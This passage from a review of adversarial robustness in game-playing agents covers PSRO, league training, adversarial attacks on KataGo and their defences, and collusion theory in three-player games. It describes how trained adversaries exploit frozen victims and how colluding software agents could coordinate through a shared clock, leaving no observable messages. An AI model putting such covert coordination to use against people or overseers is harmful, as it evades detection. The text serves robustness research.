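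The transformer had the weakness too, so the weakness doesn't depend on convolutional networks, although Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. The evidence that self-play is the cause is less direct, because the transformer also learned by self-play and the experiment did not vary the opponents. Tseng and colleagues allow that the cause could be either self-play or deep learning in general. If the cause is how neural networks generalize, a program might learn to beat every opponent it met in training and still lose to a new one.

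### How PSRO and league training work

PSRO, the method of Lanctot and colleagues, builds up a set of policies one at a time. At each round, the researchers play the policies in the set against one another and record the average results in a table. They treat this table as a small game and solve it, usually for a Nash equilibrium. The solution is a mixture that gives each policy $\pi_j$ in the set a probability $\sigma_j$. They then train a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture,

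$$\pi_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \, u(\pi, \pi_j),$$

where $u(\pi, \pi_j)$ is the average payoff of $\pi$ against $\pi_j$. The new policy joins the set, and the next round begins.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set starts with a single policy that always plays rock. The best response is paper, which is added to the set. Since paper beats rock, the equilibrium of this two-policy game is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once scissors is added, the payoff table covers the whole game, and its equilibrium is to play each policy a third of the time. No policy averages more than zero against that mixture, so the process ends.

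Unlike plain self-play, PSRO does not cycle back to rock, because it keeps the earlier policies and calculates how much weight to give each. This protects the weighted mixture, but not the newest policy on its own. A developer who ran PSRO on rock-paper-scissors and deployed only the last policy it added would have an agent that always plays scissors and loses every round to an opponent that plays rock.

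*League training* became well known through AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. A league trains several kinds of agent side by side and saves frozen copies of them during training, rather than solving a table at each step. The *main agents* are the ones the developers want to make strong. They play one another and the saved copies, and they play more often against opponents that beat them. A *main exploiter* trains to beat the current main agents, while a *league exploiter* trains to beat the league as a whole. The developers reset exploiters from time to time so that they look for new weaknesses instead of refining their attacks on old ones.

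A main exploiter therefore works much like an adversarial policy, except that its victim keeps learning. Unlike plain self-play, a league includes such an agent, so if a main exploiter finds a bizarre way to win, the main agent faces that strategy repeatedly until it learns a defence.

### What the theory promises

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO should eventually reach a mixture of policies that no policy beats. If the game treats both players alike, for example, its value is zero. The current mixture is an equilibrium among the policies in the set, so none of them averages more than zero against it. A best response that does average more than zero must therefore be a new policy, and the set grows. If the best response averages no more than zero, nothing beats the mixture, and its exploitability is zero. The set cannot grow forever because a finite game has a finite number of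 deterministic policies.

This argument assumes that each new policy is an exact best response and that the developers can run as many rounds as it takes. Rock-paper-scissors needed every policy in the game, and nobody could add more than a tiny fraction of the policies in Go. In practice, developers also approximate the best response with a learning algorithm, which may miss a way to win, as Timbers and colleagues' attacker may have done in chess. When that happens, PSRO appears to have finished even though the weakness remains.

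Czempin and Gleave (2022) point to a similar condition on self-play in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. Heinrich and colleagues showed in 2015 that *fictitious self-play*, in which each player learns to beat the average of its opponent's past policies, converges to equilibrium if reinforcement learning converges to a best response. Czempin and Gleave note that this condition may fail because of cycles or local equilibria, or because the network cannot represent the best policy.

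Training against a population of opponents directly addresses cycles. Czempin and Gleave also hope that varied opponents will push an agent out of policies it would otherwise get stuck in. With enough opponents, learning to play soundly may be easier than learning a separate answer to each. But a population doesn't help a network that cannot represent good play, and it can only train away weaknesses that some member finds. An attacker who searches longer or differently may find others. The theory doesn't specify how large a population must be to make finding them difficult, so this has to be tested by experiment.

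### Population training in two small games

Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim saw too few kinds of adversary. They trained one main agent against $n$ opponents, alternating which side learned and which stayed fixed, starting with the opponents learning. The opponents had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. After each agent had trained for 25 million timesteps, the researchers froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million.

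In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Against victims trained by self-play, the adversaries pulled ahead after fewer than 15 million timesteps on average, although some victims resisted much better than others. Against a main agent trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as long. The results for populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents are noisy, but main agents trained with larger populations generally held out longer, with smaller gains at the larger sizes.

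Training 80 opponents for as long as the main agent takes 81 times as much experience as training the main agent alone, but it did not quite double the training an attacker needed. Adversaries that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average, whereas their average result against self-play victims got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so self-play did better by that measure. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against self-play victims is less stable, which would make the comparison at 50 million timesteps unreliable.

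Their other game, Simple Push, gave a more favourable result. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The researchers could not find a successful attack on the original game. They then let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the score. With 50 or more symbols to choose from, an adversary could confuse its victim, although a perfect player would ignore them. Training against only two opponents removed most of this weakness. An adversary then needed at least as many timesteps as the victim's own training to gain an advantage, and even after twice as many its advantage was small. Populations of four, eight and 16 did no better than two.

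Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to the number of broad strategies each game allows, which is only a handful in Simple Push and larger in Laser Tag. If they are right, the population size a game requires depends on its number of distinct strategies rather than its number of positions. They also argue that the extra computation is worthwhile. A company can limit how many games an outsider plays against its agent, and a defence that stops attackers with few resources is useful even if a government could break it. Self-play also reaches a point where more training brings little improvement, so a well-funded developer can use the extra computing power to train against a population.

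The opponents in these experiments differed only in their random starting weights. A population designed for variety might do better with fewer members, but Czempin and Gleave leave that possibility to later work.

### The Street Fighter comparison

The comparison of league training and PSRO in Zihan Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, first appeared two years earlier in *FightLadder*, by Li, Ding and colleagues (2024). They trained agents to play Street Fighter from screen images, with the same character on both sides. They started from a policy that had learned to fight the game's hardest built-in opponent, and continued training it by five methods. Two of these use no population: *independent* learning, in which two agents train against each other's current version, and *two-timescale* learning, in which one of the two learns faster than the other. The other three were fictitious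 self-play, PSRO and a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side.

The researchers picked the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it, and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. They did this separately for agents on the left and right of the screen:

| Training method | Training steps, left / right | Best Elo rating, left / right | Attacker's win rate, left / right |
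|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent | 46 / 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 million | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO clearly produced stronger players, but they did much less to reduce exploitability. Li and colleagues conclude that two-player training methods like these improve robustness, and nearly all of them beat the policy that had trained only against the built-in opponent. But the attacker still won at least 88% of its games against every agent, and independent learning, which has no population, did about as well as the league. Most differences among the two-player methods are no larger than the variation between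 repeated runs, which was as much as five percentage points. Training against an opponent that also learns seems to have helped a little, but there is no good evidence in the table that having many opponents helped further.

An agent can seem robust when tested only against its training population. In one snapshot of the league during training, the left-hand main agent beat every right-hand member, past and present, except the opposing main agent. The league's best agents were still vulnerable to a new attacker, and human testers could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moments.

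Supporters of population training still have several fair replies. Czempin and Gleave claimed only that a population delays a successful attack, and Li and colleagues' win rates do not measure that delay, because they let the attackers train until they stopped improving. The agents were also far from expert, since most were rated below the built-in opponent. And every population grew from the same starting policy, which probably limited its variety.

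To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues used the same learning algorithm with the same settings to attack every agent, but fixed settings may suit some victims better than others. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 versions of a learned attack, each with different settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. That attack tampers with what the agent observes, but the same problem applies here, so small gaps between win rates may partly reflect how well the attacker's settings suited each victim.

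### Training KataGo against the attacks

Tseng and colleagues studied two defences that expose KataGo directly to its weakness. Both test whether a Go program can generalise from examples of an attack, though neither uses a broad population of opponents.

KataGo's developer had already begun *positional adversarial training*. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions that contained rings. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as the developer added new arrangements found by Go players online. This training worked against the original cyclic adversary, but not against attackers that trained further. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from December 2023 with two new adversaries, one that built rings and another that exploited a different kind of mistake. The developer added positions from both attacks in February 2024. The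 researchers then trained another ring-building adversary, which won 56% of its games against the strengthened network of May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

In their own defence, *iterated adversarial training*, the researchers first trained KataGo against the cyclic adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued alternating for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This mixture was meant to teach it a defence without weakening its ordinary play. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, usually losing only a few percent of games. The researchers attacked it with the last adversary in the series and with two others that they trained separately.

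| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack, larger rings | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari", trained separately | 512 visits | 81% |
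| After nine rounds | "Atari", trained separately | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| After nine rounds | "Stall", trained separately | 512 visits | 91.5% |
| After nine rounds | "Stall", trained separately | 4,096 visits | 5% |

The figures come from Tseng and colleagues and from two pages on FAR AI's website, *Positional adversarial training* and *Iterated adversarial training*. They don't show that KataGo got worse between December 2023 and May 2024, because a different adversary with more training attacked the later network.

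Both defences helped. The original cyclic adversary won about 97% of its games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the two separately trained adversaries nearly always lost at that setting after the nine rounds. Their failure is only limited evidence of protection, because although training plateaued for both, better attack settings might have taken them further. The last adversary in the series did get further, with 26% of the computing power that had gone into its victim.

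The atari adversary is the best test of whether the victim's defense generalized. The researchers started it from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, and gave it no access to the programs from the intermediate rounds. It still found a ring attack. Its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, and after about 500 GPU days it was winning more than 60% of its games against the victim at 256 visits. At that level of search, the victim was quicker to exploit than the original KataGo had been, even though it had trained against nine adversaries.

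The gift attack also matters because it doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, predicting that it can capture one back. The rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, so it cannot recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that should be dead comes back to life. KataGo's developer found that in these positions the network's predictions don't change when the repetition rule does. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so ordinary training does little to teach the network the exception. The trap is only two or three moves deep and search usually finds it, but KataGo still played into it at 512 visits, well above the level that Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman.

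Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand give a rough idea of how much harder the defences made them for a human. He managed the gift attack only with KataGo's search effectively turned off, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. With the ring attack on the December 2023 network, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. But the attack with larger rings was easier to learn, and after two failures he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits.

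### Why nine rounds are not a population

A supporter of population training can reasonably object that these defences had too little variety to test the idea. The adversaries in all nine rounds descended from one ancestor and attacked rings of stones. KataGo kept training on games from earlier rounds, so it did not simply forget those adversaries, but it met only one new opponent at a time.

*PoolFlip* (2025) gives some evidence that this matters, from a simulated security game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource. A defender trained with a form of PSRO coped better with new attackers than one trained by iterated best response, which learns to beat one opponent after another. The PSRO defender did best when the new attacks were timed like those it had trained against. However, the researchers made the new attackers by changing the timing of existing ones,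 not by training them to beat the defender, so the result concerns unfamiliar opponents rather than adversarial policies.

To a human player, the ring attacks used by the nine rounds' adversaries differ only slightly, and a defence against one works about as well against the next. But a change in the shape of the small group inside the ring, or in the size of the ring, was enough to make KataGo fail again. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population should match the number of broad strategies. A few opponents might be enough if the ring attack counts as one strategy, but the number could be enormous if every variant counts separately, as the developer's account of the network's flaws implies.

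Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding it. But the collection would be hard to build, because training the adversaries in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power, and for training methods that let the defender learn more from each attack. They also suggest that PSRO might find strategies like the ring attack automatically and train the program to resist them.

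Tseng and colleagues also suggest the method behind DeepNash, a program that learned to play the board game Stratego. The method changes how self-play learns so that play moves towards an equilibrium, and it does not depend on collecting a varied set of opponents. They note that Stratego's game tree is about 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's, so the size of Go need not rule the method out. If it removed the ring weakness, the weakness would be due to the way KataGo uses self-play, but training against varied opponents would not be the only way to remove it.

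### The missing test in Go

Researchers could test this view directly by training a strong Go program in a league or with PSRO, freezing it, and attacking it with adversaries that played no part in its training, but no one appears to have reported doing so. The experiments with population training in small games and Street Fighter used agents far weaker than KataGo, and the work on KataGo did not use a broad population, so neither shows that population training protects a strong program.

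The computing power required is one likely reason. Training eighty adversaries, the size of the largest population in Laser Tag, would take about 178,000 GPU days if each needed as much computation as the original cyclic one, or 11 times as much as KataGo's own training. Starting each adversary from an earlier one would take much less computation but would make them more alike. Researchers could run a smaller but useful experiment by training two modest Go programs with the same total computing power, one by self-play and one with exploiters, and comparing how much training a new adversary needs against each. They would have to tune the adversary separately for each program and test it at several levels of search, because judging by the atari adversary's record, the defence would seem to fail badly at 512 visits and succeed at 4,096.

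In the summer of 2026, after the published attacks, KataGo's developers released a new network design based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it describes ordinary play. No test of the new network against trained adversaries appears to have been published, so the most recent measurements of KataGo's robustness are of the May 2024 network. The change of design alone is not much reassurance, given how the earlier transformer fared against the ring attack.

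## The view that coalitions are the main danger when more than two play

The ring attack worked because KataGo made a mistake that a better player would have avoided. With three or more players, an agent can lose to two opponents who cooperate even if it makes no mistake, as in a simple coin game.

### The three-player coin game

Three players each choose heads or tails and show their choices at the same time. If all three match, nobody pays. If one differs from the other two, the odd player pays 1 to each of them. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) solve this game, which they call "odd man out", in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*.

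If all three players flip fair coins, one of them, the victim, is the odd one out in a quarter of the rounds and pays 2. In half the rounds one of the others is the odd one out and the victim collects 1. In the remaining quarter all three match. The victim's average payoff is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

If one opponent always shows heads while the other keeps flipping, the victim is still odd in a quarter of the rounds and still collects 1 in half of them, so it still averages 0. The same is true if that opponent always shows tails or mixes the two. The opponent who changed also averages 0, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all three players to flip fair coins. A lone adversary therefore cannot lower the victim's average as long as the third player keeps flipping.

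Suppose instead that the two opponents secretly share one coin and both show whichever face it lands on. The victim cannot see the coin, so whichever face it chooses, it matches them half the time and is the odd one out half the time. The victim loses an average of 1 per round, and each colluder earns an average of 0.5.

The result changes if the two colluders have to randomise independently. Let one show heads with probability $y$ and the other with probability $z$. The victim's average is

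$$3y + 3z - 4yz - 2 \ \text{ for heads}, \qquad y + z - 4yz \ \text{ for tails}.$$

When $y + z \le 1$, tails is at least as good as heads. Since $(y+z)^2 - 4yz = (y-z)^2 \ge 0$, we have $4yz \le (y+z)^2 \le y+z$, so tails averages at least 0. The same argument works for heads when $y + z \ge 1$. A victim that responds well to the two probabilities therefore cannot lose on average, so its loss to the first pair came from the randomness that pair shared and kept private.

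The shared coin is also hard to notice. Each colluder's record looks like fair flips on its own, and only comparing the two shows that they always match. Even a victim that discovers this has no better move, though it can complain or leave the game.

### Why a frozen victim is worse off

The calculation for independent colluders assumes that the victim can respond to $y$ and $z$, which a frozen victim can't do. If it flips a fair coin forever, two opponents who always show heads will take 1 a round from it without sharing any randomness. A victim still learning would soon show heads too and stop losing.

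This holds for any frozen victim, because a random mixture of joint plans does no better against a fixed policy than the best plan in the mixture. The colluders only have to agree on a plan beforehand. They need shared randomness hidden from the victim only if the victim can adapt. Two copies of the same program might carry out such a plan by accident.

The fair coin is not a bad policy, however, because no policy can guarantee a better average than −1. A victim that shows heads with probability $p$ loses an average of $2(1-p)$ to two players who always show heads and $2p$ to two who always show tails, and one of these losses is always at least 1. Training against every possible pair of colluders would not change that. A victim that always shows heads can lose 2 a round, and training could reduce that loss to 1, but the remaining loss comes from facing a coalition.

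### How common the problem is

Buck and colleagues compare three values for the victim in symmetric zero-sum games. The first is its result at a symmetric equilibrium, which is always 0. The other two are its results when it plays a best response to colluders who agree on their probabilities but randomise independently, and to colluders who share randomness. Small changes to the rules produce quite different patterns in these values.

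| Game | Equilibrium | Independent colluders | Colluders sharing randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd man out | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Odd man in | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, odd man in | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Odd man out, lone tails collects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In "odd man in", the two players who match each pay 1 to the one who differs. The colluders show one head and one tail every round. The victim must match one of them and pay, even if it knows the plan, so the colluders gain nothing by keeping it secret. The rock-paper-scissors version has the same payments when exactly two players match, and none when all three choices are the same or all differ. If one colluder always plays rock while the other picks paper or scissors at random, the victim loses half a point a round. It loses another sixth of a point if the colluders share randomness.

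In the last row, a player who is alone in showing tails collects from the other two instead of paying them, while the rule for heads stays the same. A player who shows tails can then never lose, so collusion brings no profit.

Buck and colleagues call games in which no kind of coalition gains anything "somewhat rare". They also prove that in continuous Guts poker, a simplified three-player poker game, colluders who randomise independently gain nothing.

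### Team-maxmin equilibrium

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) gives economists a general model of this situation, in which a team of $n-1$ players with identical payoffs faces one other player. Papers in this field call the lone player the adversary because they are usually written from the team's point of view, but here the lone player is the victim and the team is the coalition.

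If $u_T$ is the team's payoff and $a$ the victim's move, the best that the team can guarantee itself is

$$v_{\text{ind}} = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}} \min_a u_T(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1},a)$$

when each member $i$ randomises independently with probabilities $x_i$, and

$$v_{\text{cor}} = \max_{p} \min_a u_T(p,a)$$

when the members share randomness and can choose any joint distribution $p$ over their combined moves. Every team strategy that achieves $v_{\text{ind}}$ is part of a Nash equilibrium, the *team-maxmin equilibrium*. As *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) recounts, von Stengel and Koller proved that no Nash equilibrium pays the team more. If the colluders in the coin game pool their winnings, $v_{\text{ind}}$ is 0 and $v_{\text{cor}}$ is 1.

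*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) gives an example in which two teammates play against a victim, and the team wins 1 if all three players' pennies match and nothing otherwise. The team can guarantee at most a quarter on average if the teammates flip independent coins, and a half if they share one. But if the victim has to commit to its probabilities first, the team gets at least a half without a shared coin, because both teammates can choose whichever face the victim shows more often. The order of commitment therefore matters with an uncorrelated team, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game perfect players get the same average whichever of them commits first. This is why freezing the victim helps the colluders.

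*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) measures how much shared randomness helps a coalition. It rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and defines the *price of uncorrelation* as $v_{\text{cor}}/v_{\text{ind}}$. If each of $n$ players has $m$ moves, this ratio is at most $m^{n-2}$, and some games reach the limit. For example, suppose four colluders win only if all of them name the number from 1 to 10 that the victim has chosen. Independent guesses succeed once in 10,000 rounds and a shared guess once in ten, so the ratio is 1,000, the limit for five players with ten moves each. The coin game also reaches the limit for its size, since its two values become 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling. In other games the ratio is 1, so shared randomness does not help.

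### Agreeing beforehand and talking during play

In a game with many moves, colluders may also learn private information as they play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) therefore distinguishes between teams that can communicate before and during play, only before play, or not at all. A team's value stays the same or falls as it loses each of these chances to communicate.

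Their example of a "spy" shows how a team can gain by talking during play. One team member sees the victim's move but has no real choices of its own, and its teammates win only if they all name that move. The team always wins if the spy can report the move, but if the members can only agree on a plan beforehand, they win on average once in $m$ games, where $m$ is the number of possible moves. Poker players who tell each other their cards gain in a similar way, since no plan made before the deal can include the cards.

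A plan made beforehand can still be elaborate. Farina describes it as a set of envelopes, each containing a complete strategy for every member, from which the team draws one at random before the game. The members can draw the same envelope without meeting by feeding the time on a common clock into the same random-number generator. The clock can be public as long as the victim doesn't know the procedure. Two software agents could do this easily, and an observer would find no messages between them.

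These worst cases come from games designed to reward coordination. In the games Celli and Gatti generated at random, teams lost extremely little by not communicating, which is a reason to doubt that colluders can gain a lot in every many-player game. However, they measured what communication adds for a team that already shares a goal, and sharing a goal can itself be worth a lot. Basilico and colleagues show that players who want the same thing but each choose their own best response can end up in an equilibrium arbitrarily worse for them than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with two teammates and two moves per player.

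### Does the difficulty of computing a plan protect the victim?

Finding good strategies for colluders is sometimes very hard, mostly when they coordinate least. When members randomise independently, the team's payoff depends on products of their probabilities, and a search can get stuck at plans that no small change improves. Basilico and colleagues review proofs that finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is hard even with a fixed number of players, and that closely approximating its value is also hard. The exact solution may require irrational probabilities.

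A joint distribution removes those products. In a one-round game, linear programming can then find the best plan efficiently, although the table of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of colluders. In longer games, the problem is still hard if the team can only talk beforehand. A team that can talk throughout is effectively one player, so Celli and Gatti can give an efficient algorithm for that case. More communication therefore makes the coalition both stronger and easier to optimise.

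In *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals describe the related problem of finding any exact Nash equilibrium against a team as complete for the class CLS, whose hardest problems have no known efficient algorithm. This difficulty does little to protect a victim whose policy is frozen, because an attacker does not need an equilibrium to beat a fixed policy and can train the two colluders together, as if they were one agent playing both seats.

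### Equilibria meant to resist groups

A natural response is to look for a strong Nash equilibrium, which no group can leave with a gain for every member, but many games have none. The coin game has three Nash equilibria: everybody shows heads, everybody shows tails, or everybody flips a fair coin. In each, two players can both gain by changing their play together. If everyone is showing heads, two players can switch to tails and collect 1 each from the third.

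The strong equilibrium also rules out too much. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both defect would gain by switching to cooperation together, so the game has no strong equilibrium. But each would then gain by defecting again, so the joint switch is hardly credible. In 1987 Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed the *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, which must withstand only those joint changes that no smaller group within the coalition would want to break. The coin game fails this test as well, because neither of the two players who switch can gain by switching back.

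Moreno and Wooders's *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (1996) extends the idea to agreements that use shared randomness. In their example, two players each win 1 from a third if all three pennies match, and each pay it 1 otherwise. The game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, but it does have a stable agreement in which the pair both follow one coin flip and the third player flips another coin. All three then average 0, whereas the third player would average +1 if all three flipped separate coins. The agreement is stable because the pair have already colluded, so a coalition-proof agreement can leave a victim as badly off as an attack would.

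In the coin game, not even that kind of agreement lasts. One colluder can tell the victim how the shared coin has landed, so that the two of them both show the opposite face. The other colluder then pays each of them 1 every round, which raises the informer's income from 0.5 to 1 and the victim's from −1 to 1. Similar offers break every other agreement in this game, so it has no coalition-proof equilibrium of this kind either. Moreno and Wooders prove that one exists if, after the players discard moves that are always worse than another, some agreement is at least as good for every player as all the alternatives. In a zero-sum game, this condition holds only if each player's payoff is the same under every remaining agreement.

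### Pluribus

The lack of a guarantee hasn't prevented strong play. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a six-player poker program that learned a basic strategy by self-play, starting from random moves. After each practice hand, it estimates how well each alternative action would have done and raises the probability of those that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to an equilibrium. With six players it might not, and Brown and Sandholm doubt that playing an equilibrium would be wise even if they could compute one. They aimed instead to beat elite human players consistently. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimate would cost about $144 to rent for that time.

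Pluribus also searches ahead during a game. In this search, each player may continue with the basic strategy or with a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. This guards against opponents who change style, but Brown and Sandholm do not describe anything in the search that would guard against two opponents who know each other's cards.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25, which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high win rate against players of this quality. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

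They discuss collusion only for the second format, in which five copies of Pluribus play one human. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents and has no information about who they are, so the copies "could not intentionally collude" against the human. This rules out recognising a partner or sharing cards, but five identical strategies could still have an unintended advantage, like that of two programs in the coin game that both always show heads.

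In the first format, the professionals played under fixed aliases, did not know who else was taking part, and shared a $50,000 prize pool according to their individual performance. Brown and Sandholm explain that the aliases let players track one another's tendencies and that the money encouraged their best play. They don't present either as a precaution against cheating, but the anonymity would have made a partnership difficult to arrange, and the prize money would have made it costly to lose chips for a partner's benefit. The matches show that Pluribus beats strong opponents who play for themselves, but not how it would do against a coalition. Colluders who could practise against a copy would benefit from its fixed strategy, but Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money.

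### What colluders have to manage

People who doubt that coalitions are the main danger reply that calculations like those for the coin game leave out the hard part of colluding, which is finding a partner. Random seating and changing aliases make this harder for strangers, although agents that meet repeatedly might recognise a partner by its opening moves.

Coalition members also have to learn to work together. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) examines three-player games in which one player's policy stays fixed and the other two learn, each from its own reward. In Odd One Out, the best symmetric alliance has each learner match the fixed player three-quarters of the time, but neither learned to match it. The learners also missed the best alliance in a second game, Matching. Ordinary training can therefore miss a profitable coalition. This result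 is weaker evidence about an attacker who trains both agents for their combined winnings, because the difficulty came from each learner pursuing its own reward.

Finally, colluders have to divide the gains. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) points out that treating a coalition as a single player is valid if its members have identical payoffs. Agents with separate owners have different payoffs. A poker player who keeps folding strong hands to help a partner needs some way to get paid, and the informer in the coin game shows how a victim might buy one colluder off.

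An attacker who owns both agents avoids most of these problems, since it can set their plan in advance and cares only about their combined payoff. Adding the second agent takes little extra work because, as Hammond and colleagues note, a trained agent is easy to duplicate. The attacker still has to get both agents into the same game as the victim, so limiting how many agents one owner can enter may protect the victim better than training it further.

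The rules can also make collusion unprofitable, as in the version of the coin game where a lone tails collects. But showing tails is then always safe, which leaves little of the game. Banning private messages changes the game less, but it would not stop colluders who share a clock, or the pair in odd man in, who only need to remember which of them shows heads.

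## How agents trained for many-player games stand up to adversaries and colluders

In some games a coalition can beat even a perfect player. Agents trained for many-player games are far from perfect, so a single adversary may be enough to beat them. Researchers have placed adversaries among the victim's opponents, its teammates, and bystanders.

Many of the victims in this research learned by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a central component sees what every agent observes and does, and uses this to work out which actions helped the team. Afterwards each agent acts alone on what it can observe. MADDPG, QMIX and MAPPO are three widely used algorithms of this kind. In QMIX, for example, each agent $i$ estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own possible actions, and another network combines these estimates into a value $Q^{tot}$ for the whole team, under the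 condition

$$\frac{\partial Q^{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

A higher estimate for one agent then never lowers the team's value. If each agent picks the action it rates highest, without consulting the others, the team gets the joint action with the highest combined estimate.

Training agents together works as long as everyone follows the policy learned in training. In a typical training run, however, an agent's teammates are all trying to help, so it has little reason to learn what to do when one of them isn't. Even an agent that trains among many others can see little variety in their behaviour. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues argue in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained this way are bad at telling normal behaviour in a teammate from abnormal behaviour.

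Damage from an adversarial teammate is also harder to interpret than damage from an opponent in Go. A teammate who just stops helping hurts the team, so a lower score alone does not show that an adversary has exploited a weakness. The natural control is to replace the adversary with an idle or random agent, as Gleave and colleagues did with motionless and random opponents.

### An opposing team that sees only part of the game

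Ma and colleagues attacked teams of predators in two two-dimensional games. In Predator-prey, the attacker controls the prey, and the victims are two or three slower predators that try to run into the prey. World Communication adds food, a forest that hides agents inside it, and a lead predator that can see everyone and send messages to the others. The predators had trained with MADDPG or with DDPG, which trains each agent separately. The attacker knew how many predators there were but had no access to their networks, and its prey could see the predators only some of the time.

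Ordinary victim-play is unstable when the attackers have limited sight. In a predator-prey game where the predators are the victims, this is because prey that see three predators at one moment and none at the next face quite different problems. For $N$ victims, SUB-PLAY sets up $N+1$ subgames, one for each number of victims that may be in view, and trains a separate policy for each. During play, the prey switch policies according to how many predators they can see.

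Some subgames come up too rarely to learn from. In one setting with three predators, the prey saw all three 65% of the time and none of them only 4%. The attacker therefore copies experience between subgames, mostly into those that lack data and from the ones most like them. Without this step the method is much weaker. In a test with two prey and three MADDPG predators, each hidden from view a quarter of the time, the predators caught prey trained by ordinary victim-play in 78% of episodes and prey trained with subgames alone in 83%. That fell to 73% when the attacker also kept the best version of each policy found during training, and to 58% when it copied experience as well.

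Ma and colleagues score the predators by combining the catch rate and the number of collisions. SUB-PLAY reduced this score to between 52% and 59% of the baseline on average, depending on what limited the prey's view. Training the prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators.

The baseline was weak, though, because its prey moved in a straight line at a fixed speed and changed direction at random after a collision. The trained prey ran to the edge of the map at top speed and then dodged, which looks more like competent fleeing than a trick. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators.

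Two comparisons suggest that the prey had nevertheless learned something specific to their victims. First, prey trained by self-play alongside predators were no harder to catch than the simple prey. In the test above, the predators caught the self-play prey in 92% of episodes and the simple prey in 90%. Second, hand-written predators caught the SUB-PLAY prey more often than the simple prey, in 31% of episodes compared with 26%, and in World Communication the rates were 44% and 30%. This is a small version of the non-transitive pattern in Go. Ma and colleagues attribute the SUB-PLAY prey's worse results to their constant top speed, which makes them likely to run into something.

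### Situations that a strong football team handles badly

TiZero is a much more capable victim. It plays eleven-a-side football in the Google Research Football simulator. It trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, through self-play and a hand-designed series of tasks. Each of its ten outfield players chooses its own actions, and the game's software controls the goalkeeper.

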